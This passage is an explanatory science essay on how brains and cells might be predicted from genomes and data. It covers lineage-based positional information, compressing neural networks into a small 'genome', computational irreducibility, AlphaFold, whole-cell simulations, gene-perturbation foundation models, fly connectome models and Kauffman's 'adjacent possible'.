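Many developmental rules require cells to behave differently in different places, so a cell needs some way to detect where it is in the embryo. One solution is a chemical that spreads from a source and becomes weaker with distance, so that its concentration depends on position. This works well in a fly embryo, which is small. Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2012), in *Positional information, in bits*, measured the activity of four genes there and found that together they specify a cell's position to within about 1% of the embryo's length.

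Simple diffusion works only over about 50 to 100 cells, and a growing brain is much larger than that. In *A lineage-based model of scalable positional information in vertebrate brain development*, Kerstjens, Engert and colleagues (2026) propose that cells also inherit information about their position from their ancestors. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A new theory of brain development* compares this to people settling near their parents, so that after many generations people with shared ancestry live in the same region without any coordination.

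Kerstjens, Engert and colleagues (2025), in *Eigengene reveals invariant global spatial patterns across mouse and fish brain development*, an earlier account of the work, give the model in detail. Let c be a list of how active each gene is in a cell. When the cell divides, each daughter gets

c(daughter) = c(parent) + δ

where δ is a list of changes, different for each daughter. The model doesn't explain the chemistry behind these changes and uses random numbers in their place. It also assumes that daughters stay close to each other.

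The difference between the first two daughter cells is still the easiest to detect after many divisions. The first division separates all the final cells into two families, while each of the next two divisions separates only half of them. If all the changes are of similar size, the first difference accounts for about twice as much of the variation among the final cells as either of the next two. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted combination of genes that varies most from cell to cell. In the model, that combination distinguishes the descendants of one of the first two daughters from those of the other, and the two groups occupy separate regions of the tissue.

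To look for such a pattern in real brains, Kerstjens and colleagues used published measurements of 1,256 genes in mice, taken at eight stages from embryonic day 11.5 to day 56 after birth. The activity of single genes changed a great deal over this time, but the combination found at day 11.5 divided the brain into much the same upper and lower regions at every later stage, with a squared correlation of about 0.7 or more between the maps. It also did so in larval zebrafish (0.8), using only the 45 genes the two datasets share. Random sets of about 50 genes gave largely the same map, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few special genes.

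A comparison simulation modelled tissue in which cells resemble their neighbours but inherit nothing. A pattern spanning the whole tissue appeared only if cells influenced others up to half the tissue's width away. When the influence was local, the combination found early on was barely correlated with the later pattern (a squared correlation of 0.05).

The persistence of the map is the strongest evidence for inheritance. Kerstjens and colleagues also found that each region divides into smaller regions in the same way, as expected if the pattern follows the cells' family tree. They note that signals between cells could produce nested regions too, but only if the signals reached across the whole organism, and those regions wouldn't stay the same over time. Their model of signalling is very simple, though, and they accept that a more elaborate one might keep a pattern stable. The most direct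 test would be to trace which cells descend from which, but they haven't done this. They also don't know whether the brain uses the pattern or it is just a by-product of cell division. They present inheritance as working alongside chemical signals, which probably set up the division between upper and lower regions before the earliest stage in their data.

*Transcription factor codes patterning neuronal groundplans of the cerebrum* provides some independent support for the importance of ancestry. It reports that groups of neurons that share a lineage make up the major anatomical classes in the cerebrum, and identifies proteins needed to produce their broad features.

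The pattern might help guide axons. An axon may have to pass through ten regions on its way to a target. Storing separate instructions for each stage of each journey would take about 10¹⁰ neurons × 10⁴ targets × 10 stages, or 10¹⁵ instructions. *Constructive connectomics* (Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas, 2022) suggests that an axon could instead retrace its neuron's family tree. Its tip would first move towards tissue that resembles the neuron's parent, then towards tissue that resembles earlier ancestors, and then down another branch to a distant cousin. In a balanced tree with 10¹⁰ neurons, no journey would need more than about 33 generations up and 33 down.

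In simulations based on the mouse data, axons reached specific distant targets this way, and the resulting wiring looked broadly plausible. The simulations assume that a growing axon can recreate the gene activity of its neuron's ancestors in reverse order, but they do not specify how.

The scheme is appealing because it needs no more information for a human brain than for a mouse brain. But short descriptions can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to wire a brain, so we also need to know whether any of the wiring they can produce is useful.

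### Growing a network from pairs of labels

Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial neural networks, in which adjustable numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. They used a small network as the "genome" and a much larger one as the "brain". The large network had to recognise handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. It had 784 inputs, 800 neurons in the middle and 10 outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers in all.

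Each neuron has a label of ten binary digits, rather like the ten surface molecules in the earlier example. For an input neuron the label gives the position of its pixel, and for a neuron in the middle it is just a serial number. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. Doing this for every pair produces the whole large network. (Separate small networks handled the two layers of connections and the adjustable thresholds of the middle neurons.)

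The researchers trained both together by repeating three steps 500 times:

1. Train the large network on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small networks to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with those that the small networks produce.

They then tested the large network on new images before giving it any further training.

| Numbers in the "genome" | Compression | Correct before training |
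|---|---|---|
| 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% |
| 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% |
| 613 | 1,038-fold | about 79% |

A network with random weights gets about 10% right, and the same network reaches about 98% after ordinary training. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights that the small networks had produced, accuracy fell to chance, so their success depended on which connections had which weights.

They had hoped compression would keep only what is generally useful about images. To test this, they trained the compressed digit network to recognise clothing. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

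Harder tasks gave better results. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a network with about 1.4 million weights got 76% right before training at 92-fold compression and only 56% at 361-fold, compared with 89% when fully trained. When the network then learned to read house numbers, the compressed version gave as good a start as a full copy of the weights. Copying only the first layer worked better with compression, and the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the training images instead of 4.8. Copying only the last two layers was worse than starting from random weights. The early layers seem to contain features that help with many kinds of image, and the last ones features specific to the original task.

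Compressed networks started out more accurate but did not learn faster. On the photographs, a compressed network improved at the same rate as an ordinary one that had already reached the same accuracy.

The researchers also tried tasks in which a network learns from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, performance before training stayed nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated running animal allowed only 4.9-fold compression in the main test. In that test, ordinary networks often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs, while the compressed ones ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. This fits the idea that a short description leaves out odd tricks that work only in one setting, though the learning curves come from just four training runs.

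These results show that some useful networks have short descriptions, but they are far from showing how a genome builds a brain. The networks were compressed hundreds- or thousands-fold, whereas a list of the cortex's connections is a few hundred thousand times the size of the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could go much further, because the length of a neuron's label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, and 34 binary digits would be enough to label ten billion. No one has tested whether such a short description could specify a useful cortex.

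The training is also unlike evolution. Step 2 writes what the large network has learned back into the "genome", whereas animals don't pass on learned connections through their DNA. Nothing in the experiment grows, either, because the small network produces each weight in a single calculation, without cells, chemical signals or intermediate stages. Shuvaev and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment as a realistic model of development.

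### A growth process or a generative model

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that the intermediate stages of development are essential. In his view, the genome contains no picture of the finished brain, and the information in a brain has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) quotes his account, in which the products of the genes active at each step determine which genes will be active next. A step may be possible only at one moment, because it depends on the state that all the earlier steps have produced. The publisher writes in its summary of the book that the self-assembling brain "knows no shortcuts". In the terms used here, Hiesinger claims that brain development is computationally irreducible.

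In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) also reject the blueprint metaphor. No stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular part of the brain in the way that part of a blueprint corresponds to part of the product. They are wary of calling the genome a program too, because that suggests explicit instructions carried out in sequence, with every detail fixed in advance.

Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to part of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The encoder reduces a picture of a horse, for example, to a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a picture. After training on many horses, the decoder can also turn new lists into pictures of horses that never existed. No single number has to stand for a leg or a tail, because the features of the picture depend on all the numbers together. In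 the comparison, evolution is the encoder, DNA is the short list and the growing embryo is the decoder. Variational autoencoders also involve chance, so they produce varied members of a type, much as genetically identical animals turn out slightly different.

The comparison is weakest for encoding, because no process calculates a genome from an animal the way an encoder calculates a short list of numbers from a picture. Evolution only produces variants, some of which survive. Mitchell and Cheney list the difference between evolution and the methods used to train encoders among their open questions.

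Both accounts hold that the genome acts only through development and that the details of the outcome vary. They also agree more about the role of time than the autoencoder comparison suggests. An ordinary decoder is finished before use, but Mitchell and Cheney stress that an embryo must build its own decoders as it grows, and that each stage changes which parts of the DNA are accessible. Hiesinger describes much the same feedback.

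Hiesinger emphasises the sequence of steps in development, while Mitchell and Cheney emphasise the range of outcomes towards which it tends. They describe the genome as shaping a landscape in which growth tends to run downhill to a viable animal of the right type. If many paths lead to the same valley, we may be able to predict the outcome without following any one path. Their view therefore leaves more room for a shortcut to predicting the general form of a brain, though they don't claim to have found one.

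### Is there really no shortcut?

The genome's small size doesn't prove that brain development has no shortcut. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment, a short description determines a large network, yet we can calculate any single weight from two labels without calculating the others. The lineage model also has a shortcut. To find one cell's gene activity after 33 divisions, we add the 33 changes along its line of descent to the starting values and ignore the other 8.6 billion or so cells.

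Feedback between successive stages is also not enough to rule out shortcuts. Every cellular automaton uses each row to produce the next, yet rule 90 still allows enormous jumps. Hiesinger's claim also requires that the feedback in an embryo can't be simplified, as seems to be true of rule 30. This is plausible, because the changes at each cell division depend on signals from other cells, so working them out may require following much of the embryo. But nobody has proved it for embryos or any other natural system.

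People often predict what a brain will be like without simulating its growth. Anyone can predict that a kitten will have a cat's brain, and we could learn a good deal about someone's brain from an identical twin's. These predictions work because the same or a very similar genome has already gone through development, just as anyone can look up a cell of rule 30 that Wolfram has already calculated. A real shortcut would have to predict brains from genomes that have never produced an animal.

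Coarser models of growth can also avoid much of the computation. The three-rule model of the fly's visual system leaves out nearly all the chemistry inside the cells. Researchers at the technology company Cognizant have trained a cellular automaton, with a neural network as its rule, to reproduce measured connections between parts of the mouse brain. Such models still run step by step, but each step can replace a vast number of molecular events. However, biologists worked out the fly model's rules by watching flies develop, and the automaton was trained on data from a finished mouse brain. Neither model can predict the brain that an unfamiliar DNA sequence would produce.

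Researchers know of no general shortcut for predicting a brain's detailed structure from a new genome, but one may exist.

### Predicting, copying and building a brain

Even this weaker claim applies mainly to predicting a brain from its genome. Finding out what an untried genome would produce apparently requires following development in some detail, by simulating it or growing the animal. Even a perfect simulation would give only one of the brains that the genome might produce, because chance affects the outcome. Genetically identical Purkinje cells in the cerebellum never have exactly the same branches.

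Copying a brain that has already grown doesn't require reproducing its development. We can copy the weights of Shuvaev and colleagues' large network without knowing the labels, the small networks or anything about the training. Similarly, someone with a complete record of a brain's neurons and connections would not need to understand how they formed. Obtaining that record and getting the copy to behave like the original may both be extremely hard, but these are problems of measurement and modelling, and they would be no harder if development were irreducible.

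Someone who wants to build another system with the same abilities has even more freedom, since the new system needn't have the same wiring. Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, however, reports his view that artificial networks won't come close to human-like intelligence without a growth process of their own. His argument would be strong if intelligence depended on features that only growth can produce, but irreducibility doesn't show that it does. Even if a particular brain can only be grown, a quite different system might do the same things.

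The digit experiment is a small example of this, since the network that started from random weights and learned in the ordinary way ended up more accurate than the compressed ones were before training. Hiesinger could reply that learning is also a long process in which information unfolds with time and energy, and that even the compressed networks needed 500 rounds of training to find their "genome". That is true, and training may well have no shortcut. If so, an engineer can't skip the training, but it is still an open question whether anything has to grow.

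## How well models predict cells, organisms and brains

Biologists can try to predict how cells and brains behave without first settling whether these systems are computationally irreducible. Several groups have tried, and their failures are informative if we can tell what caused them.

A prediction may be wrong because data are missing, the model is poor, or there is no shortcut to simulating the system step by step. Data were missing if the errors shrink when researchers add measurements, and the model was poor if a different one does better with the same data. Researchers can attribute the error to the lack of a shortcut only if a step-by-step simulation gets the answer right from the same information and every quicker method fails. Repeating the experiment also helps, because the difference between the two results gives an idea of the irreducible error.

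### Why AlphaFold works although folding is hard

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into one shape. Computer scientists study a simplified version, the HP model. Each unit of the chain either repels water (H) or attracts it (P), and the chain lies on a square or cubic grid without crossing itself. Two H units form a contact if they are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain, and the best fold has the most contacts. The chain HPPH, for example, has no contacts when straight and one when bent into a square.

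On a flat grid, a chain of 21 units has about 900 million possible shapes, counting rotations and reflections separately. *A Parallel Trajectory Swapping Wang–Landau Study of the HP Protein Model* (2016) reports a proof that finding the best fold is NP-complete in two and three dimensions, so a fast method for every HP chain would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. The paper concludes that no method can find the best fold in polynomial time. This follows only if some problems in that class have no fast method, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

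Many proteins fold in less than a second. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, too many to sample one by one in that time. Biologists call this puzzle Levinthal's paradox.

*Computational complexity of the landscape I* argues that the hardness results for protein folding concern the worst cases, whereas evolution selects the easiest ones. Random chains of amino acids generally don't settle into a single shape. A protein that kept getting stuck partway through folding would be of little use to an organism, so natural proteins are a small and very unusual sample of the possible chains. Many of them can refold after heat or chemicals have unfolded them.

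AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, needs to work only on this sample. It also uses the slightly different versions of the same protein found in related species, which the HP problem doesn't provide. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across these versions, they probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold learned to use such patterns from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had already determined. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 10⁻¹⁰ m, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

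AlphaFold is a shortcut in the full sense, because it gives a protein's final shape without following the chain as it folds. A simulation that advances 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per step needs a trillion steps for a protein that folds in a millisecond. AlphaFold doesn't contradict the theorem, though, since nobody claims that it finds the best fold of an arbitrary chain.

AlphaFold is weaker on proteins that move. It normally predicts one shape, but many proteins work by switching between several. Some stretches of protein are disordered, meaning they never settle into a fixed shape. When DeepMind and its partners ran AlphaFold on nearly all human proteins in 2021, it gave confident positions for only 58% of the amino acids, and much of the remainder is probably disordered. AlphaFold is also unreliable at predicting the effects of mutations. Changing one amino acid can make a protein unfold, but AlphaFold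 often predicts almost the same shape as before.

Missing data probably explains much of this. The training structures are mostly single, stable shapes, with few examples of proteins in motion or of mutants that failed to fold. Predicting a single shape is also wrong for disordered regions, where a good prediction would give a range of shapes and their probabilities. A fair test would be to train a network on many measured mutants and see whether it does better on proteins it has never seen. A lack of computational shortcuts would become a serious explanation for the errors about motion if long simulations reproduced the movements correctly but networks trained on many such simulations could not.

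### Simulating a whole cell

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how the protein folds. Whole-cell models do simulate the processes they predict, representing every known molecule in simplified form. Karr and colleagues published the first such model in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with one of the smallest known genomes.

According to the review *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, that model has 1,900 parameters taken from more than 900 publications. It divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, each modeled with its own kind of mathematics. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* explains that the model runs each process separately for one second of simulated time. The processes then exchange results through a shared description of the cell.

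*Genome-Scale Reconstruction* reports that simulating one cell division takes ten hours on a cluster with 128 processor cores, about as long as the real cell takes to divide. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports about one day on a single core for a slightly modified model. These figures would roughly agree if the cluster simulated a separate cell on each core, and *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* mentions 128 simulated cells.

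That review calls the results "completely consistent" with experimental data on the cell's doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with 1,900 parameters from the literature already contains a great deal of experimental data. It is also hard to find out which parameters are wrong. Raising and lowering each of them once would take 3,800 runs, or more than ten years on one core. (Many probably matter little, as in the sloppy models described earlier.)

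The newest whole-cell model covers JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome researchers cut to 493 genes. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the bacterium's complete cell cycle in space and time, including growth and division.

| | *M. genitalium* (2012) | JCVI-syn3A (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 525 | 493 |
| Real cell cycle | About 10 hours | 105 minutes |
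| Computing time per cycle | About a day on one core | Six days on two graphics processors |

The figures for JCVI-syn3A come from R&D World's *Scientists simulate the entire life cycle of a minimal cell in 3D*, which also reports that the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one.

Some of the data used to validate the simulations also guided them, so those data can't test them independently. Technology Networks' *Living Cell Simulated at Nanoscale Resolution* reports that measurements of DNA copying and of the symmetry of cell division "guided and validated" the simulations. Thornburg and colleagues also used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* reports that, in the average of 50 runs, the cell copies its DNA between minutes 5 and 50. The paper uses a copying speed of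 100 base pairs per second, based on measurements in a related bacterium. At that speed, two copying machines that start together would need about 45 minutes to copy a genome of 543,000 base pairs, so simple division gives the same answer as the simulation.

The model could fail a harder test, such as predicting how the cell grows after losing a gene or in a medium the modellers haven't used. Such a failure might simply reflect missing knowledge. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that an earlier model of JCVI-syn3A found 30 essential genes of unknown function. Researchers have since assigned functions to all 452 protein-coding genes, but partly by inferring them from evolution and predicted structure.

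The simulation runs about 80 times slower than the cell, so observing the bacterium reveals its doubling time sooner than simulating it does. This doesn't show that the cell is irreducible, since a faster computer could run the same steps in less time. The simulation already simplifies the cell enormously, since following every atom for 105 minutes would take more than 10¹⁸ steps. If it passes the harder tests, biologists will have a compact model of the cell that leaves out almost all of its physics.

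### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

No comparable simulation exists for a human cell, which is far larger. Many biologists have the narrower goal of predicting how turning one gene up or down will change the activity of all the others. Laboratories can measure this by altering a gene with CRISPR tools and counting the RNA molecules in each cell. But the roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, and responses differ between types of cell, so nobody can test every pair in every type.

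Several groups have trained large neural networks, called foundation models, on the gene activity of millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of untried experiments. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five of these models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods.

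Their first test used a line of leukaemia cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. The simple method just added the separate effects:

change with A and B = change with A alone + change with B alone

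The changes are logarithms, so if turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and turning up gene B quadruples it, the rule forecasts an eightfold rise when both are turned up. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did.

Adding works well because the combined effect of two genes seldom differs much from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear departures from that sum in 5,035 of 124,000 measured responses, or about 4%. A sophisticated model could be most useful in those cases, but none of the seven models identified them better than a rule that always predicts the same gene activity as in untreated cells.

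In the second test, the models predicted the effects of altering single genes that were not altered in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or a prediction that was just the average response to all the alterations in the training data.

Two further results suggest why. During training, some of the networks had learned numerical descriptions of genes or of the effects of changing them. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put these descriptions into the linear model, it did as well as the original networks or better, so the networks were making poor use of what they had learned. The best method overall was a linear model trained on gene changes in a different cell line. Data on millions of unaltered cells, which made up most of the foundation models' training data, added little by comparison.

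The benchmark used only four datasets, all from cell lines that are cancerous or grow indefinitely in culture, so its results may not extend to healthy tissue. Its main finding has held up in other studies, though. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (July 2026) reports a similar result for a related task.

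### Is the average really a good prediction?

Defenders of foundation models reply that these comparisons depend on the measure of success. Suppose switching off gene A raises the activity of gene X by 1 unit and switching off gene B lowers it by 1. A forecast that uses the average of the two effects predicts no change for either gene and is wrong by 1 each time. A model that predicts +3 for A and −3 for B is wrong by 2 each time, so it scores worse. But only this model tells the two genes apart, which may be what a biologist searching for a drug target needs. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and describes the matter as undecided.

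Changing the measure can also make a model look better than it is. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a public contest in 2025 in which teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells. One of its scores rewarded predictions that distinguished between the effects of different genes. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that teams could raise this score by making all their predicted changes larger. Almost every entry had a larger average error than the baseline, and the models did not consistently beat simple baselines across all the measures. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data.

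The 2026 contest was harder. Teams had to predict responses in six cell lines for which they saw only unaltered cells, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). They could use any data from other cells. The final ranking combined six measures. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese account of the contest, reports that the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. Two independent researchers came second with 0.3348. They had no laboratory and relied on 222 public datasets.

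All of the top five teams started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted the results to fit the new ones. Previous experiments had already covered at least 277 of the 300 genes in the test. The teams were therefore partly looking up an answer. What they had to predict was how a new kind of cell would differ, and the models were bad at this:

| | Real cells | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of responses to the same gene in different cell lines | 0.55 | 0.77–0.89 |
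| Genes that respond to one change | 22–44 | About 500 (Illumina), 122–136 (third-placed team) |

These figures come from the practice round. In the final round, the models did noticeably worse on a brain-tumour line, where a typical change affected 102 genes, than on the other two lines, where it affected 25 and 32. Illumina describes its predictions as highly accurate. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said at the award event that current models add little to what one could learn by measuring another cell line, and the figures in the table support this view.

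CellGemma, which Google DeepMind released in December 2026, may have gone further. It predicts how a cell's response differs from the average one. Google's *CellGemma* claims that the model captures nearly 50% more of the biological signal than a simple average. The Russian report *ИИ Google нашёл препараты, которые помогли уничтожить устойчивые опухолевые клетки* (2026) puts the figures at about 49% of the extractable signal, against 33% for the average, across 32 datasets. These are the developer's own results, and others have yet to check them.

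Google and its academic partners also used CellGemma to look for drugs that would help engineered immune cells recognize thyroid cancer cells. They tested five of its suggestions in the laboratory. The best one raised the level of the target protein in all three cell lines and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells in two of them. The model can therefore find useful candidates, but testing five drugs shows little about how many good ones it missed.

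### Noise, data or no shortcut?

Some of the error in these forecasts comes from measurement. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds such models, reports that performance fell steadily as measurements became noisier in a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. Many current techniques detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. They also destroy the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after a change.

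But noise can't be the whole explanation, because CellGemma's 49% is a share of the signal that the experiments could in principle reveal after excluding noise. About half of that signal is still missing, and a laboratory could recover more of it by repeating the experiment.

The remaining errors seem to come from both missing data and poor models. Adding data from experiments that alter genes helps much more than adding data from unaltered cells, which suggests that the right data are scarce. Illumina won by a wide margin using experiments in more than 200 cell lines, though its method also differed from its rivals'. The success of simple models shows that the larger networks made poor use of their data. If errors stop falling as laboratories add cell lines, and no new kind of model does better, it will become more plausible that no shortcut exists. Showing this would still require a detailed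 simulation that succeeds where the quick methods fail, and nobody has one for human cells.

### What a wiring diagram predicts

Researchers who model the fruit fly brain have an advantage over those who model human cells because they have a nearly complete list of its parts. The connectome of the adult fly's brain covers more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. It shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how a neuron responds to its inputs.

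Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, estimated the unknown properties of neurons and synapses by assuming that the circuit's function was to detect motion. They built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, then trained it to detect motion in videos, adjusting the unknown properties but keeping the wiring fixed. The network's responses agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies, even though they used no recordings of neural activity to train it.

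The task supplied much of the information that the wiring lacked, so the wiring alone did not predict this activity. Motion detection is also an unusually convenient task because researchers know what the circuit should compute and can score the network's answers, which they can't do for most parts of a brain. Copies of the network with different starting values did not all reach the same solution, so the wiring and task together do not determine every detail.

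In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the fruit fly's whole central brain without training the model on a task. Its simple neurons added up their inputs, gradually lost charge and fired when the total passed a threshold. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, activity spread to neurons that control feeding. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the predictions about which neurons take part. The researchers also used the model to identify a small circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

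These results are impressive for such crude neurons, but they concern short paths from a sense organ to a movement. Unlike a real brain, which is always active, the simulated one is silent until someone stimulates it. It also leaves out the hormone-like signals that change with hunger or arousal, so it can't show why a full fly ignores sugar that a starving one would eat.

Researchers can also use wiring to predict functions that nobody has yet observed. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from connections alone that six cell types probably help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. Such predictions are valuable because experiments can disprove them.

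Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same connectome. Some analyses find a short path between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could easily spread across the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* treats neurons as linear units and finds that activity stays mostly within small, independent groups. According to the paper, researchers will have to disturb neurons in experiments to determine how far signals actually travel.

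An ordinary computer can run 125,000 simple neurons step by step, so computing power is not the main obstacle to predicting the fly's brain. The model lacks information about synapses, chemical signals and the state of the animal. Researchers could test how much this matters by measuring these things in a single circuit and adding them to the model. If the forecasts improved, the earlier errors came from missing data; if not, the simulated neurons are probably too simple. Researchers don't yet have a detailed simulation that predicts the brain's behaviour well, and they need one before they can ask whether a shortcut could predict that behaviour without simulating every step.

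## Evolution and culture as systems that change their own rules

Models of a cell or a fly's brain treat the list of parts as fixed. Over long enough periods, though, evolution adds parts, and old ones take on new uses. Beckage and colleagues argue that this makes living things irreducible in a different way from a gas, and human societies irreducible in yet another way.

### Three orders of irreducibility

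A system has first-order irreducibility, in their terms, if its rules and the possible states of its parts stay fixed while it runs. The molecules of a gas always collide according to the same laws, and a cell in rule 30 is always black or white. In second-order irreducibility, the rules and possible states change as the system runs. For example, birds could not carry seeds to islands until they could fly, so the evolution of flight changed the rules for how plants spread. Third-order irreducibility belongs to human societies, where people also foresee new possibilities and bring them about. Somebody imagined a network of linked computers before anyone built the internet, which then made social networks and cloud computing possible.

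Beckage and colleagues give three reasons for placing living things in the second order. The first is that a trait's function depends on its context. Feathers may have kept dinosaurs warm long before they helped any animal fly. The swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that helps a fish stay at a given depth, probably developed from the lung of an air-breathing fish. (Beckage and colleagues write that the bladder also holds water, which is wrong but doesn't affect the argument.) Biologists call such a change of use an exaptation.

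Evolution also creates new traits, which make other traits possible. Flight led to many new species of birds. Seabirds now carry so many nutrients from sea to land that their presence can determine whether a landscape is grassland or shrubland.

Finally, members of the same species differ. A tree that flowers early may be the first to seed an empty patch of forest, or it may lose its flowers to a late frost. The equivalent in a cellular automaton would be two white cells with identical neighbours following different rules.

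### Changing rules on top of fixed ones

Fixed rules can describe individuals that differ from one another. We can give each cell of the automaton a second property that records its type, and use one rule table that covers every type.

Rules that change over time can be treated the same way. Suppose each cell has a colour and the number of the elementary rule it currently follows, and both change depending on the neighbours. The rules seem to change to someone who sees only the colours, but colour and rule number together make up the state of an ordinary automaton, with 2 × 256 = 512 possible states per cell and one fixed rule table.

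*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) studies automata whose rules vary with time. It calls their behaviour open-ended if they take longer to repeat than an isolated automaton of the same size would, and follow a course that no isolated one follows. With a fixed rule, a ring of five cells must start repeating within 32 steps. If a second ring of five cells sets its rule, the two rings have 1,024 joint states, so the first can go up to 1,024 steps before it must repeat. Of the three kinds of changing rule the paper tests, the kind that depends on the system's own state was the best at producing open-ended behaviour. According to *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020), life appears to evolve open-endedly, but the larger system around it need not.

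Second-order irreducibility may be first-order irreducibility described at a higher level than physics. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics in a forest are the same as they were before the first tree grew. Beckage and colleagues do not show that a simulation of that physics would have to change its rules when feathers or flight appeared.

The distinction still matters to ecologists because they can't simulate a forest atom by atom. Their models describe species and traits, and can go out of date. Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, point out that climate change may bring together species that have never met, so nobody has data on how they will interact. They conclude that the effects of climate change and the success of invasive species are computationally irreducible. But their evidence mostly concerns missing data, which more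 computation wouldn't supply, and better data might make a quick forecast possible. Pennekamp and colleagues (2017) contrast this pessimism with reports that models of ecological mechanisms predict several quantities accurately and reliably.

### The adjacent possible

Stuart Kauffman, a co-author of both papers, calls the set of things that could come next the "adjacent possible". He introduces the idea with chemistry in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009). If a collection of molecules can react to form new kinds of molecule, those new kinds are its adjacent possible. Swim bladders were not yet in the adjacent possible of life on Earth before there were many-celled organisms, but they entered it once there were fish with lungs.

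Each step into the adjacent possible also changes what can come next. Once fish have swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium might evolve to live inside one, although natural selection didn't produce the bladder for that purpose. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, say that the bladder "enables" the worm's evolution but doesn't cause it.

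Longo and colleagues compare evolution with billiards to argue that no laws govern it. To predict how the balls will move, a physicist first specifies every combination of position and momentum that the table allows. The laws of motion then determine a path through these possibilities from any starting state. For evolution, Longo and colleagues take the relevant variables to be functions, such as hearing or pumping blood. New functions keep appearing and nobody can list them beforehand, so nobody can write equations for them. They accept that physics may fully explain how a heart works once hearts exist.

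Kauffman's argument depends heavily on using functions, such as hearing and flight, as the variables. He suggests that many mutations start with a quantum event whose outcome no law determines, but he also notes that quantum theory fixes the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The argument therefore leaves open whether a law governs the atoms, even if no law can be written for the functions.

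Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, objects that Kauffman's theory doesn't explain what belongs in the adjacent possible. Natural law can't determine this, because evolution is supposed to escape it, and neither can human intuition, because we are supposed to be unable to foresee the possibilities. Without some other criterion, cannibal zombies are as possible as swim bladders. Using physics and chemistry to set the range would bring back a fixed space of possibilities at a lower level.

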